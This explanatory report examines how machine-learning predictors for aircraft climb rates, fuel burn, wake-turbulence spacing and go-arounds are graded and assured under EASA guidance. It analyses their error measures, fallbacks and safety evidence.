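This list shows that the network still relies on the old estimate of climb and descent rates, although EASA describes it as a replacement for the software that produces that estimate. In effect, it learns how actual rates tend to differ from the BADA rate for a given airline, aircraft or route. The list contains neither take-off mass nor weather. The network can infer typical loads indirectly, since an airline's flights to a distant airport usually carry more fuel. It can learn seasonal patterns from the date, but it has no information about an unusually hot afternoon or a strong wind on a particular day.

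### The network and its results

The network has six hidden layers of 512, 512, 256, 256, 128 and 64 neurons. With ten inputs and one output, this amounts to about half a million adjustable weights. Training adjusted them to minimise the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and actual climb rates regardless of its sign:

MAE = (|*y₁* − *ŷ₁*| + … + |*yₙ* − *ŷₙ*|) / *n*,

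where *y* is the actual rate and *ŷ* the prediction. The developers tried several error measures and found that this one gave the best results on the test set. Using the test set to make that choice weakens its value as an independent check, though with so many samples the effect is probably small.

EASA presents plots of predicted against actual climb rates. The network's predictions scatter much less around the actual values than BADA's. EUROCONTROL also compared the mean squared errors of the two methods, using the smoothed climb rates as the reference.

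EUROCONTROL replayed three days of traffic with the old and new methods to see whether better climb-rate predictions improved the traffic forecast for the whole network. EASA gives the scores without a unit, so only the relative improvement is meaningful.

| Day replayed | Within the training period? | Improvement in average score | Improvement in maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | Yes | 5.5% | 10.7% |
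| 10 August 2020 | Yes | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| 18 December 2020 | No | 4.6% | 8.5% |

EASA calls these improvements significant. They are consistent, but modest compared with the improvement it describes in climb rates, perhaps because a sector count also depends on departure times, routes and controllers' instructions. The most informative day is 18 December, the only one from outside the training period, and it shows the smallest improvement. One day cannot establish that the model performs worse on new traffic, but a test over several later months could.

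### Grades, safety case and fallback

EASA classifies the system as Level 1A because the neural network only makes the trajectory more precise and suggests no decision or action. Several steps separate the prediction from the people and programs that use the trajectory. SWAL 4 already applies to the Network Manager's flight-plan and flow-management systems.

The Network Manager does not control aircraft, so Krastev carried out a safety support assessment, which examines whether a service will still meet its specification. Participants considered how the new software could fail, traced each failure's effect on three services, and worked back to possible causes. An error affecting one or a few trajectories could send incorrect flight data to users, distort the traffic forecast, or lead to an incorrect transponder code, the four-digit code that identifies an aircraft on radar. A failure affecting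 many trajectories could interrupt a whole service. Krastev found new possible causes of known service failures, but no new kinds of failure.

The main protection is being able to fall back on the old calculation. Curtain has to check each prediction against set criteria to detect incorrect values, and switch to an alternative such as the BADA tables when necessary. The network's software has to return an error code if it detects a bad prediction itself, and an alarm has to sound if predictions take too long. If all this works, a detected failure will leave flow managers with a forecast at least as good as the one they have always had.

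Undetected errors are harder to handle. In the earlier example, both 2,000 and 1,600 feet per minute are normal climb rates, so a check for implausible values would accept either. Curtain could instead reject predictions that differ too much from BADA, but a narrow limit would discard predictions that correct a bad BADA estimate, and a wide one would let large errors through. Because the BADA-based rate is also an input to the network, an error in the BADA tables could affect both methods.

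A programming fault in the software could do much more harm than a poor forecast for one flight. The software runs inside the process that calculates trajectories because this is faster, and EASA describes that process as mission-critical because the flow-management system goes down if it fails. The safety case calls for load tests and for monitoring of memory, disk space and processor use.

The network is required to handle up to 100 requests per second, but the expected 300 million trajectories a day average almost 3,500 per second. The flow-management system runs several trajectory processes in parallel, which could explain part of the difference if each has its own copy of the network. Many recalculations may also not need a new climb rate.

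The security assessment covers only the development of the model. EUROCONTROL considered the risk that someone might corrupt the training data or the model, and judged that isolation from the internet and control over data sources were sufficient protection. It accepted the risk of theft because a stolen copy would not harm the organisation.

### What the example leaves open

EASA considers that EUROCONTROL has carried out most of the expected learning-assurance activities. The example covers data and training more completely than the limits of the model.

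| Subject | What EUROCONTROL provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and AI level | Users, services and reasons for Level 1A | An explicit operational design domain |
| Safety support | Failure analysis and 18 requirements | Evidence that the finished system meets them |
| Data | Sources, cleaning steps and version control | Whether the test set is independent by flight |
| Trained model | Architecture, training record and test results | Generalisation bounds and stability tests |
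| Model in the operational software | Replays of three days | Robustness to abnormal inputs |
| Explainability, human factors and ethics | Nothing specific | Any objectives that apply at Level 1A |

The missing ODD matters most because the fallback depends on it. The training data covers the airspace of the 44 states in the European Civil Aviation Conference and excludes yo-yo flights, which level off, descend and climb again. These limits suggest part of an ODD, but without a definite rule, Curtain has no basis for deciding whether to use the network for a yo-yo flight.

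EASA states that robustness remains to be investigated, for example with unknown airports and unknown aircraft types. Airports are probably the easier case. The network receives their coordinates, which worked better than codes, so a new airport close to known ones has similar input values. A new aircraft type lacks this advantage because the software converts each type to a number using a table built from the training data. The software can also replace an invalid input with an acceptable value. If it did this for an unknown type, the network would return a normal-looking climb rate for the wrong aircraft, and nothing would trigger the fallback. Sending all unknown types to BADA would be safer.

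### Why average error is a poor measure of safety

The average error can fall while the worst predictions get worse. Suppose one model is wrong by 100 feet per minute on every one of 1,000 flights, and a second is wrong by 60 on 990 flights and by 2,000 on the other ten. The second model has the lower mean absolute error, 79 against 100, but its forecast is useless for ten flights. Squaring the errors before averaging reverses the ranking because it gives large errors more weight. The mean squared error is 10,000 for the first model and about 43,600 for the second.

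The choice of error measure also affects what a network learns. Suppose that 60 per cent of otherwise identical flights are light and climb at 2,000 feet per minute, while 40 per cent are heavy and climb at 1,600. If the mass cannot be inferred from the inputs, the prediction with the lowest mean absolute error is the median, 2,000, which is exactly right for the light flights and 400 too high for the heavy ones. Minimising the squared error would give the mean, 1,840, which is 160 too low for the light flights and 240 too high for the heavy ones. Either prediction may be good enough for counting flights, but a predictor that consistently overestimates the climb rate of heavy aircraft is dangerous when used to keep aircraft apart.

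An absolute error also doesn't show whether the prediction was too high or too low. After five minutes, the aircraft in the example is 2,000 feet lower than predicted, which is twice the vertical separation minimum. A conflict detector using that forecast could show it passing safely above traffic that it will meet. An error in the other direction might produce a false alarm. The 2018 paper *Flight Level Prediction with a Deep Feedforward* used a neural network to predict altitudes after take-off, up to flight level 285. It aimed to reduce false alarms, which distract controllers and may make them distrust the system, while keeping missed conflicts reasonably rare. A developer of such a tool needs separate figures for each kind of error. The Network Manager sends its trajectories to control centres as well as flow managers. A centre that used them for separation would need its own safety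 assessment, and the SWAL 4 evidence would probably be too weak.

Large errors on a small group of flights also have little effect on the average. If a new aircraft type makes 50 of the day's 30,000 flights and its predictions are wrong by 600 feet per minute instead of the usual 100, the overall average error rises by less than one foot per minute. Similarly, a few hot days add little to a three-year average, even if every departure on those days climbs more slowly than predicted.

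The relationship between the inputs and the climb rate can also change after training, which engineers call drift. An airline may put more seats in its aircraft or tell its crews to climb at a different speed, and airspace designers may raise the level at which departures must stop climbing. The inputs stay within the range seen in training, so a check for unknown values would not detect the change. Using registrations as an input makes the network especially dependent on a particular fleet.

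The safety case is weak on this point. Krastev assumes that the network cannot produce incorrect rates for one flight after another, because testing would reveal such a fault before the software entered service. Testing can reveal faults that affect the test data, but not those caused by an aircraft type or procedure introduced two years later, which could affect every flight that uses it. The monitoring criteria count reported incidents, service interruptions and hours of unavailability over 12 months. A slow decline in accuracy might not show up in these counts until users complained or the error rate passed the limit for an interruption.

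Monitoring would be easy to improve, because radar measures the actual climb rate within minutes of take-off. EUROCONTROL could compare predicted and measured rates every week for each aircraft type, airline and airport, and go back to BADA for any group whose errors grew.

### Better information about each flight

Obtaining the missing mass would also improve the forecast. Airlines can include the take-off weight in their flight plans, but only about 30 per cent of flights in EUROCONTROL's network do so, roughly 3 million in 2023. Most airlines keep the weight confidential because it could reveal how they balance fuel against time. Gheorghe (2024), in *Prediction of Aircraft Take-off Weight using Machine Learning*, therefore tried to predict the weight from flight plans and airport weather forecasts. For this master's thesis, which she worked on at EUROCONTROL, she trained several models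 on 80 per cent of the data from flights at Amsterdam Schiphol and tested them on the other 20 per cent.

The best model used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. Its average error was 1.71 per cent on the training data and 2.17 per cent on the test data, or about 1.5 tonnes for a 70-tonne aircraft. Requested cruising speed influenced the prediction most, followed by the distance between the airports and the aircraft type.

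Gheorghe then applied the model to Paris Charles de Gaulle and Brussels South Charleroi. She concluded that it did not depend on the type of airport, but that the mix of aircraft and airlines in the training data affected how well it worked at other airports. A change of fleet would expose the same weakness in the climb-rate network. It is also unclear how well the model works for airlines that keep their weights secret, because they may load their aircraft differently from the airlines in the training data, all of which disclose theirs.

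Her most useful result for trajectory prediction is that more accurate weights were not enough to improve the trajectories. The missing mass is therefore only part of the problem, and she recommends investigating other factors, especially the speeds that aircraft fly during the climb.

A new flight-plan format, FF-ICE, could provide both. In a presentation on the format, Lalor lists take-off mass, the airline's own 4D trajectory, and climb and descent speeds and performance among the new information. Verelst (2026), in *FF-ICE Operator Perspective*, reports that the airline association IATA strongly supports FF-ICE and wants the current format to end before 2034. However, Gheorghe notes that the mass field is optional, so airlines may still withhold it. A predictor would then remain useful for flights without the data, and developers would have to retrain it as the available inputs changed.

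### Operational status

It is unclear whether the climb and descent predictor is in operational use. In February 2021, Krastev described it as exploratory and left the final safety evidence to a future software release, subject to a decision to implement it. EASA reported in Issue 02 (March 2024) that EUROCONTROL had delivered the prediction software to the flow-management system and adapted Curtain to use it. That would allow the replays of past traffic, but it does not show that flow managers use the predictions for live flights. *AI for the Aviation Network* (Cramet, 2024) lists flight prediction among the Network Manager's AI activities but does not give its status.

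## Predicting fuel burn

Air traffic service providers need fuel figures to report emissions, compare routes, and check whether a new procedure, such as a smoother descent, saves fuel. They cannot measure fuel burn directly, and airlines rarely share their fuel records, so they estimate it from the aircraft's trajectory, recorded by radar, and its type, given in the flight plan. Each tonne of fuel saved avoids about 3.15 tonnes of CO2, so an error in the fuel estimate carries over directly to the emissions estimate.

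*Gate-to-Gate CO2 Emissions*, published by EUROCONTROL with EASA in December 2025, describes how EUROCONTROL calculates fuel burn for European traffic. The Network Manager's database supplies each flight's positions, altitudes and times. EUROCONTROL adds the times when the aircraft left its stand, took off, landed and parked, and its Advanced Emission Model then calculates the fuel burned in each segment. Below 3,000 feet the model uses a standard landing and take-off cycle from engine certification, and above that it uses BADA. Analysts can total the fuel by state, airline or phase of flight. The calculation uses physical models and tables instead of machine learning, so EASA's AI levels do not apply to it.

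### From mass and speed to fuel flow

A physical model works backwards from the aircraft's motion. Thrust has to balance drag, and any surplus makes the aircraft climb or accelerate:

*T* = *D* + *m* × *g* × (*climb rate* / *V*) + *m* × *acceleration*,

where *T* is thrust, *D* drag, *m* mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *V* airspeed. The trajectory supplies the climb rate and acceleration. The model multiplies the thrust by a coefficient for the engine, speed and altitude to get the fuel flow, subtracts the fuel burned from the mass, and moves on to the next segment.

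Mass also affects drag, because a heavier aircraft needs more lift and producing lift creates drag. In level flight at a fixed speed and altitude, drag is roughly

*D* = *a* + *b* × *m*²,

where *a* is the drag of pushing the airframe through the air and *b* × *m*² is the drag that comes with lift. Both *a* and *b* depend on speed and on air density, which falls with altitude.

Suppose a 65-tonne airliner in cruise has 24 kilonewtons (kN) of the first kind of drag and 16 kN of the second, lift-related kind. If its engines burn 60 kg of fuel per hour for each kilonewton of thrust, the fuel flow is 40 × 60 = 2,400 kg per hour. If the aircraft is actually 5 per cent heavier, the lift-related drag rises to 17.6 kN and the fuel flow to about 2,500 kg per hour, so a 5 per cent error in mass causes a 4 per cent error in fuel flow. In a climb at 2,000 feet per minute and 210 metres per second, the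 same 65-tonne aircraft needs another 31 kN of thrust, and this extra thrust is directly proportional to mass.

### How much of the error comes from mass

Radar gives altitude and ground speed, and a wind forecast converts ground speed to airspeed. Neither provides the take-off mass, which roughly 70 per cent of flight plans omit. Kačar and Ćulibrk note in *Fuel Burn Prediction from Open Flight Trajectory and Meteorological Data* (2026) that physical models can keep their error below 5 per cent when the trajectory data is good and the take-off mass is known. When the mass is unknown, some methods have to assume a starting value and correct it repeatedly, and their results are sensitive to the starting conditions.

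EUROCONTROL's independent Performance Review Commission, which measures how well European air navigation works, has tried to fill the gap with open competitions. In its 2024 challenge, teams estimated take-off weights. The best model had an error of less than 2 per cent, according to the commission's *Open Data* (2026). In the cruise example, a 2 per cent error in mass would change the predicted fuel flow by about 1.6 per cent.

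Aircraft mass is the most obvious missing input, but it may not cause the largest error in a total. EUROCONTROL compared its estimates with the actual fuel burn of 1.19 million flights in 2019 and found that it had underestimated the total by 2.3 per cent on average. The relative difference was generally smaller on longer flights, which suggests that cruise was not the main source of error. In a second comparison, which used onboard data from 4,504 flights by the airline Vueling in 2023, the underestimate was only 0.6 per cent. These data also allowed a comparison by phase of flight.

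The estimates for climb and cruise matched the recorded fuel well. The largest error was in descent, where the estimates were too low, while those for the approach and ground phases were too high. These errors almost cancelled out. A wrong mass probably does not explain the descent error, because the engines are often near idle and idle fuel flow depends little on mass. EUROCONTROL has not yet found the cause. However, good totals for climb and cruise do not rule out mass errors on individual flights, since a model can assume too much mass for some aircraft and too little for others. The second comparison covered only one airline and five routes, each flown in one direction, so prevailing winds may have affected the result.

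### Learning from recorded flights

Machine learning can replace the drag and engine formulas with patterns learned from recorded flights. An airliner's recorder stores the fuel flow many times a minute, together with altitude, speed and climb rate. Each record becomes a training example, with the measured fuel flow as the value to predict. A model for use in ATM can take only information available on the ground as input, which is much less than the recorder holds.

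Meister took this approach to a related quantity in *Thrust Estimation for Departing Jet Aircraft Using Position Data*. He trained a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, on flight-recorder data to estimate the rotational speed of an engine's low-pressure compressor. Noise simulations need either this speed or thrust, which is closely related to it, but often only position data is available.

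Recorder data can also show differences between aircraft of the same type. As aircraft age, their engines lose thrust and burn more fuel, but manufacturers' data is identical for every aircraft of a type. CORDIS's *Harnessing AI to minimise the environmental impact of aviation* explains how the EU-funded project PERF-AI applied machine learning to flight data to measure this change for each aircraft. A model that receives only the type has to average over old and new aircraft.

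According to *A Physics-Guided Gradient Boosting Framework for Open-Source Aviation Fuel Estimation*, many of the most accurate fuel-prediction methods rely on proprietary flight-recorder data from particular airlines, aircraft types or operating conditions. As a result, other researchers cannot easily reproduce the results, and the models may not transfer to mixed traffic.

*On the Generalization Properties of Deep Learning for Aircraft Fuel Flow Estimation* (2024) tested how well a neural network estimates fuel flow for aircraft types missing from its training data. The average error was below 1 per cent for types in the training set and between 2 and 10 per cent for new types that resembled them. Adding random noise to the aircraft and engine parameters improved the results for new types, probably because it made it harder for the network to memorise the exact values that identify each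 known type. The larger errors for new types matter most in emissions reports when airlines renew their fleets, because a jump in error could look like a change in fuel efficiency.

### The 2025 fuel challenge

The Performance Review Commission's 2025 challenge took its fuel data from short text messages that aircraft send over a data link called ACARS, rather than from recorders. Some of these messages state the fuel on board, and volunteers collect them with inexpensive radio receivers. *Aircraft Fuel Burn Estimation*, by Sun, Spinielli and Strohmeier, describes how the messages were combined with the position signals that aircraft broadcast. The difference between two successive fuel reports is the fuel burned in between, and the positions show how the aircraft flew during that time.

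The messages do not include units. "FOB 177" could mean 177 kg, 177 pounds, or either value multiplied by 10, 100 or 1,000. To choose among these eight readings, the organisers ran OpenAP, an open physical model, on each flight and selected the reading that best matched OpenAP's estimate of fuel burn. OpenAP also needs the aircraft's mass, so they assumed 80 per cent of the maximum take-off mass for every flight. This was enough to separate readings that differ by a factor of two or more, but the organisers acknowledge that some labels are still wrong.

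The training data covered 11,037 flights between April and August 2025, divided into 131,530 intervals. Teams then predicted the fuel burned in intervals from September and October. Of the 179 teams that registered, 33 stayed to the end. Kačar and Ćulibrk entered a gradient-boosting model that used trajectories, weather data, aircraft performance records and quantities calculated from physics.

The winning team's root mean square error was 201 kg per interval, about as much as the 200 kg of fuel burned in the median interval. The typical error may be much smaller, because the measure squares each error and a few large ones can dominate it. For example, a model that was wrong by 30 kg on nine intervals out of ten and by 630 kg on the tenth would also score 201 kg. Wide-body aircraft burn far more than the median over long intervals, which leaves more room for large errors.

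Part of the measured error also comes from the labels. A fuel report can reach the database seconds or minutes after the onboard measurement. If an aircraft burns 2,400 kg per hour, an interval that appears one minute too long adds 40 kg of apparent error to a perfect prediction. Sun and colleagues found that several teams changed rank between September and October, which suggests that good results in one month did not always carry over to the next.

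### When an error reverses a ranking

Reporting fuel burn requires an accurate total, but choosing between two routes requires an accurate estimate of the difference between them. Suppose route A burns 5,000 kg and route B burns 4,940 kg, a saving of 60 kg. A 2 per cent error in the estimate for route A is 100 kg, which is more than the saving. Whether this error affects the choice depends on how much of it the two estimates share, because shared error largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

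| Error in the model | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Route ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes 2% too high | 5,100 kg | 5,039 kg | B, correctly |
| A 2% too low, B 2% too high | 4,900 kg | 5,039 kg | A, wrongly |
| Descent fuel 20% too low on both | 4,900 kg | 4,920 kg | A, wrongly |

When the predicted fuel burn of two routes is compared, an error shared by both predictions nearly cancels. A wrong mass often has this effect, because the aircraft would carry the same load on either route. It cancels less completely if the routes use different cruising levels, because lift accounts for a larger share of the drag in thinner air. The errors in the two predictions can also be unrelated, for example if the wind forecast is wrong along only one route.

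The third case assumes that route A has a long, low descent that burns 500 kg of fuel, while the descent on route B burns 100 kg. The model underestimates both descents by 20%, which removes 100 kg from A but only 20 kg from B. EUROCONTROL's phase errors could distort a comparison in the same way, even though they almost cancel out in the total. Its method is therefore better suited to estimating annual totals than to testing a new descent procedure, which changes the phase that the method estimates worst.

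If the errors on the two routes are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 100 kg, the error in the predicted fuel difference has a standard deviation of 141 kg, and the model would rank the routes wrongly about one time in three. With a correlation of 0.95 between the errors, the standard deviation falls to 32 kg, and the model would rank the routes wrongly about 3 per cent of the time. A developer of a route-ranking tool would therefore need to test the error in the difference, because accuracy figures for single flights do not measure it.

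Averaging over many flights reduces random errors. With 1,000 flights on each route, the independent errors would leave an uncertainty of only about 4.5 kg in the average difference, so the 60 kg saving would be clear. Adding more flights would not reduce the descent error in the third case.

### One fuel model at several levels

EASA lists "Engine thrust and flight emissions estimation" among the use cases in Issue 02, but gives only the heading and a note that a future revision will develop it, so Issue 02 has no worked example of how to grade a fuel model. Its general guidance covers environmental protection, where the initial safety assessment means showing compliance with the environmental requirements. That guidance concerns the characteristics of aircraft and other products, so it does not fit an ATM tool very well.

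The general definitions are enough to grade three imagined products that contain the same trained fuel model, with identical weights.

| Use | AI level | Likely result of a wrong fuel estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly emissions report | 0, or 1A if an analyst works with the estimates | Wrong emissions figures |
| Display that ranks routes for a controller | 1B | The controller chooses a route that burns more fuel |
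| Automatic reroute | 2A or 2B | The system sends the flight along a route that burns more fuel |

For the yearly report, software estimates the fuel each flight burns in the background and adds up the results. This fits Level 0 as long as nobody works with the estimates or bases a decision on them. If an analyst searched them for inefficient routes, the system would move to Level 1A.

The display is Level 1B because it helps the controller choose between options. If it showed only the fuel burn of the current route, it would be Level 1A. The automatic system selects the route with the lowest estimate and sends it to the cockpit. Whether it is Level 2A or 2B depends on how it shares work and authority with the controller. The machine learning still only estimates fuel, but the level applies to the whole task.

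In all three uses, the direct effects of a wrong estimate are environmental and financial. If the controller or the system picks route A over route B, the flight burns an extra 60 kg of fuel and emits about 190 kg more CO2. The automatic reroute also raises a safety issue, even with perfect fuel estimates, because the most economical route may cross the path of another aircraft, enter a thunderstorm or add traffic to a full sector. With the display, the controller checks for such problems before issuing the instruction. The automatic system needs its own checks, and the required SWAL depends partly on how reliable they are.

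A Level 1 use could also affect safety. If a pilot reports low fuel, a controller might use the model to judge which airports the aircraft can still reach. A system that only showed the predicted fuel burn to each airport would be at Level 1A, but an underestimate could encourage the controller to suggest an airport that is too far away. The crew can reduce this risk by checking the suggestion against the aircraft's gauges. EASA recommends that authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for, and a developer who has tested a fuel model only for emissions should rule out this use.

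## Predictions the tower and approach controller acts on: landing spacing and go-arounds

A wrong fuel estimate mostly costs money and adds emissions. Near a runway, a controller may act on a prediction within a minute or two, and an error can bring two aircraft too close together. Two European tools make such predictions. One shows approach controllers how closely an arriving aircraft may follow the one ahead, and the other warns tower controllers when an arriving aircraft will probably abandon its landing. Both are Level 1 because the controller still decides and acts.

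### Wake turbulence and the headwind problem

An aircraft's wings leave two spinning columns of air behind them, known as wake turbulence. The wake of a heavy airliner can roll a smaller aircraft that flies into it, and near the ground the crew has little height to recover. Because the wake weakens with time, controllers keep a minimum gap between arrivals that depends on the weight categories of the two aircraft. Traditionally this minimum is a distance, which a controller can read off the radar screen.

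Keeping a fixed distance between arriving aircraft reduces the landing rate in a headwind. If the minimum is 5 nautical miles and the ground speed is 150 knots, the second aircraft covers that distance in 120 seconds, so the runway can take 30 landings an hour. If a headwind reduces the ground speed to 120 knots, the same 5 miles take 150 seconds and the rate falls to 24 an hour. EASA says the disruption is worst when it affects the first flights of the day, because the delays carry over to later ones.

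Time-based separation keeps the time between aircraft constant instead. At a ground speed of *v* knots, a gap of *t* seconds is *v* × *t* / 3,600 nautical miles. At 120 knots, 120 seconds is 4 miles, which restores the rate of 30 landings an hour.

### From predicted speed to a spacing marker

Controllers could not work out this distance for every pair of aircraft, so a tool displays it on the radar screen as a marker behind the leading aircraft. This marker, called the final target distance, shows the gap required when the leader reaches the start of the runway.

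A second marker, the initial target distance, allows for the leader slowing down before the follower. Suppose both aircraft fly at a ground speed of 140 knots until they are 4 miles from the runway, then at 120 knots. The leader takes 120 seconds to fly its last 4 miles, and the follower covers 4.67 miles in that time. The gap therefore has to be 4.67 miles when the leader starts to slow down if it is to be 4 miles when the leader reaches the runway. Using this second marker to avoid gaps that are too short or needlessly long is called optimised runway delivery.

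Some airports already use time-based separation. EUROCONTROL offers to add machine learning through a service called COAST, which trains models on an airport's own radar, flight and weather data. With these models, the tool calculates the final marker as follows:

1. It checks whether the models have proved reliable for this kind of flight and wind. If not, it switches to more cautious models without machine learning.
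2. It predicts how long the follower will take to reach the runway from various distances.
3. It converts the required time into a distance and adds a buffer for uncertainty.
4. It compares the result with the old fixed distance and keeps the smaller of the two.
5. It compares that distance with the radar separation minimum and with the gap that gives the leader time to leave the runway, and displays the largest of the three.

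If the time-based distance is 4 miles with a buffer of 0.2, the old distance is 5, the radar minimum is 3 and the runway gap is 3.4, the marker appears at 4.2 miles. The tool uses the same predicted flying times for the wake distance and the runway gap, so both could be too short if the models went badly wrong. Only the radar minimum does not depend on the models, and it keeps the marker at 3 miles or more. This helps prevent mid-air collisions, but a small aircraft 3 miles behind a heavy one could still meet a strong wake, and the leader might not leave the runway in time.

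Small errors in predicted speed also change the gap between landings. Ignoring the buffer, if the tool predicts a ground speed of 115 knots and the follower flies at 120, the marker is 0.17 miles too close and the gap lasts 115 seconds instead of 120. The opposite error makes the gap 125 seconds and reduces the landing rate from 30 an hour to 28.8.

### What machine learning contributes

*A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues) describes a time-to-fly prediction that uses a separate linear regression for each distance from the runway. Each regression predicts average behaviour, so many aircraft will arrive sooner than predicted. Gradient-boosting models then estimate the buffer. If the accepted error rate is 2 per cent, they aim for a buffer that is large enough in 98 per cent of cases.

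Better predictions allow smaller buffers. Suppose the errors in flying time are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. A buffer that is too small in 1 per cent of cases is 2.33 × 4 = 9.3 seconds, or 0.31 miles at 120 knots. If machine learning reduces the standard deviation to 2.5 seconds, the buffer shrinks to 5.8 seconds, or 0.19 miles, and is still too small in 1 per cent of cases. De Petris and colleagues put the gain in runway throughput at up to 5 per cent in light winds and more in strong ones, though this figure covers the markers and the machine learning together.

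The accepted error rate comes from existing practice. Even at a fixed distance in light wind, the time between two landings varies because crews fly at different speeds. For each aircraft type, analysts measure the median time gap and the gaps that 10 per cent and 1 per cent of pairs fall below. When the follower is exactly on the marker, no more than 50, 10 and 1 per cent of pairs, respectively, may fall below these three values in any wind.

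The limits have to hold for each kind of flight as well as overall. Developers check the error rate for each aircraft type, airline, runway and wind condition, using data kept out of training. The tool uses machine learning only for groups that pass with enough statistical confidence. For other flights, it uses average speeds for the aircraft type with large buffers, and for very rare types it assumes the worst behaviour in their weight category. EUROCONTROL's climb-rate predictor has no comparable rule for unfamiliar aircraft.

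The check can miss a problem with a particular combination of airline and aircraft type, because it examines the two separately. Suppose the test data contains 2,000 landings by one aircraft type, 100 of them by one airline. The gap is too short in five of those 100 cases and in five of the other 1,900. The type's overall rate is 0.5 per cent, so it passes a 1 per cent limit. The airline can also pass if it mostly flies other types, even though the rate for the combination is 5 per cent. De Petris and colleagues acknowledge that treating the features as independent is usually unrealistic. Checking combinations would need more data, and more flights would fall back on the cautious models.

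Developers also test the complete calculation on artificial inputs, including very rare conditions, and compare the results with a physical model. EASA lists a requirement to investigate and understand the cases where the two differ most.

### Level 1 with demanding evidence

EASA grades the final marker as Level 1A because controllers get the required separation from the tool instead of a table but otherwise work as before. It grades the initial marker as Level 1B because controllers have not normally worked out this distance themselves or trained to do so, and "must rely on" the tool for it. The whole system takes the higher grade, 1B.

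The final marker has the lower grade, but an error in it is harder to notice. If the initial marker is too close, the controller can see the gap shrink towards the final marker and intervene. If the final marker is wrong, the controller has no other distance on the screen to check it against.

For both markers, EASA envisages SWAL 3, which the service provider, the system integrator and the local authority still have to confirm. This is the most demanding level that Issue 02 currently allows. The generic safety assessment identifies three hazards:

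- **Wake encounter:** the follower arrives before the leader's wake has weakened enough.
- **Runway collision:** the leader is still on the runway when the follower arrives.
- **Mid-air collision:** the follower comes closer than the radar minimum.

Nine safety criteria cover these hazards, and all require the risk to be no higher than with fixed distances. The service provider has to show this for its own airport. The tool also falls under the certificate route for separation equipment.

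This Level 1 tool could need more evidence about its model than the Level 2 program that reallocates take-off slots, because that program's errors mostly just delay passengers. The controller makes the decision here, but uses the tool's marker directly to set the gap between two aircraft. The tool's developers therefore have to show how often the marker is wrong for particular aircraft, airlines and winds.

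### Can a controller notice a wrong marker?

EASA supports the Level 1 grade by saying that the controller keeps full authority over the arriving traffic. A controller may leave a larger gap than a marker shows, but first needs a reason to distrust the marker. With fixed distances, a controller who knows that a pair needs 5 miles can see that 4 is wrong, but with time-based separation, 4 miles may be right for one pair and wrong for the next.

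A controller would barely be able to see a small error on radar. If the radar picture updates every four seconds, an aircraft flying at 120 knots moves 0.13 miles between updates, almost as much as the 0.17-mile error caused by a 5-knot mistake in speed.

A larger error is partly visible on the screen. Suppose two aircraft approach at an airspeed of 150 knots and the tool assumes a headwind of 30 knots, but the wind has dropped to 10. The tool predicts a ground speed of 120 knots and puts the marker at 4 miles, which should give a gap of 120 seconds. The aircraft actually fly at 140 knots, so the gap is only 103 seconds, and the marker should have been at 4.67 miles. The controller can see the higher ground speed but would have to realise that it makes the marker wrong. Because the same wind error puts every marker too close, no single pair would stand out.

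The controller would also have to notice the short gap early. Increasing the gap by 0.67 miles takes two minutes if the follower flies 20 knots slower than the leader. At 140 knots, the leader is 4.67 miles from the runway two minutes before landing. After that, slowing the follower by 20 knots could not restore the full gap before the leader lands, and an aircraft close to its landing speed may be unable to slow down that much. The controller would then have to accept the short gap or send the follower around, while watching the other arrivals.

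Warnings that measure the gap against the marker would not help, because they share its error. A pilot may report a wake encounter, but only afterwards, and many short gaps cause none. The controller is therefore good at catching an aircraft that gets closer than the marker allows, but is unlikely to notice that the marker itself is wrong. The tool could detect this better by automatically comparing predicted flying times with the measured times of aircraft that have just landed, which would reveal an error in the wind input after a few arrivals. The framework that De Petris and colleagues propose covers training and validation but not monitoring in service, so the manufacturer or service provider would have to add this check.

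### Predicting go-arounds

In a go-around, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away to try again. This standard safety measure occurs in about three of every 1,000 approaches. It becomes difficult for the controller when another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway and the two planned routes conflict. The crew's first task is to fly the aircraft, so the controller may hear about the go-around late.

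SafeOPS, a research project led by the Technical University of Munich in 2021 and 2022, tried to give controllers earlier warning of go-arounds. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) describes almost two years of data from two airports. Munich had 646 go-arounds in 227,044 approaches, and the other airport had 1,237 in 377,712. The model's inputs included weather reports, the aircraft's speed, descent rate and deviation from the approach path, and the traffic ahead. It made predictions when the aircraft was 2, 4, 6 or 8 nautical miles from the runway.

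Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of go-arounds that the model predicts. The approximate counts below assume a test set with 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the total, which fits all the percentages for Munich.

| Distance from runway | Precision | Recall | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed go-arounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 88% | 34% | 44 | 6 | 85 |
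| 4 miles | 87% | 21% | 27 | 4 | 102 |
| 6 miles | 91% | 8% | 10 | 1 | 119 |
| 8 miles | 70% | 5% | 7 | 3 | 122 |

Precision looks best at 6 miles, but that figure is based on only 11 alerts, so the true value could be anywhere from about 59 to almost 100 per cent. At the other airport, precision at the same distance was 78 per cent and recall was 21 per cent.

### Why controllers accepted missed go-arounds

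The project chose this balance on purpose. A model like this estimates the probability of a go-around, and developers set the threshold above which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more go-arounds but causes more false alarms, which soon outnumber the correct alerts because go-arounds are rare. Suppose a tool caught half of all go-arounds and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of normal landings. In 1,000 approaches with three go-arounds, it would give one or two correct alerts and about ten false ones.

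Beller and colleagues report that controllers in the project wanted to avoid nuisance alerts but were not very concerned about misses. When the tool misses a go-around, controllers handle it as they do today. According to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, controllers accepted missed go-arounds as long as the predicted ones carried 90 per cent confidence. SafeOPS therefore aimed for about 90 per cent precision and 20 per cent recall, so that controllers could treat an alert as almost certain.

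The preference for near-certainty also reflects how controllers use information. *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) contrasts the tool with existing conflict alerts, which calculate where aircraft will be if nobody changes course. A go-around forecast may be wrong even if all its inputs are correct, and a busy controller has little time to consider how a probability of 80 per cent differs from one of 85. The prototype spared controllers that comparison by colouring the aircraft's call sign red when the probability passed the threshold.

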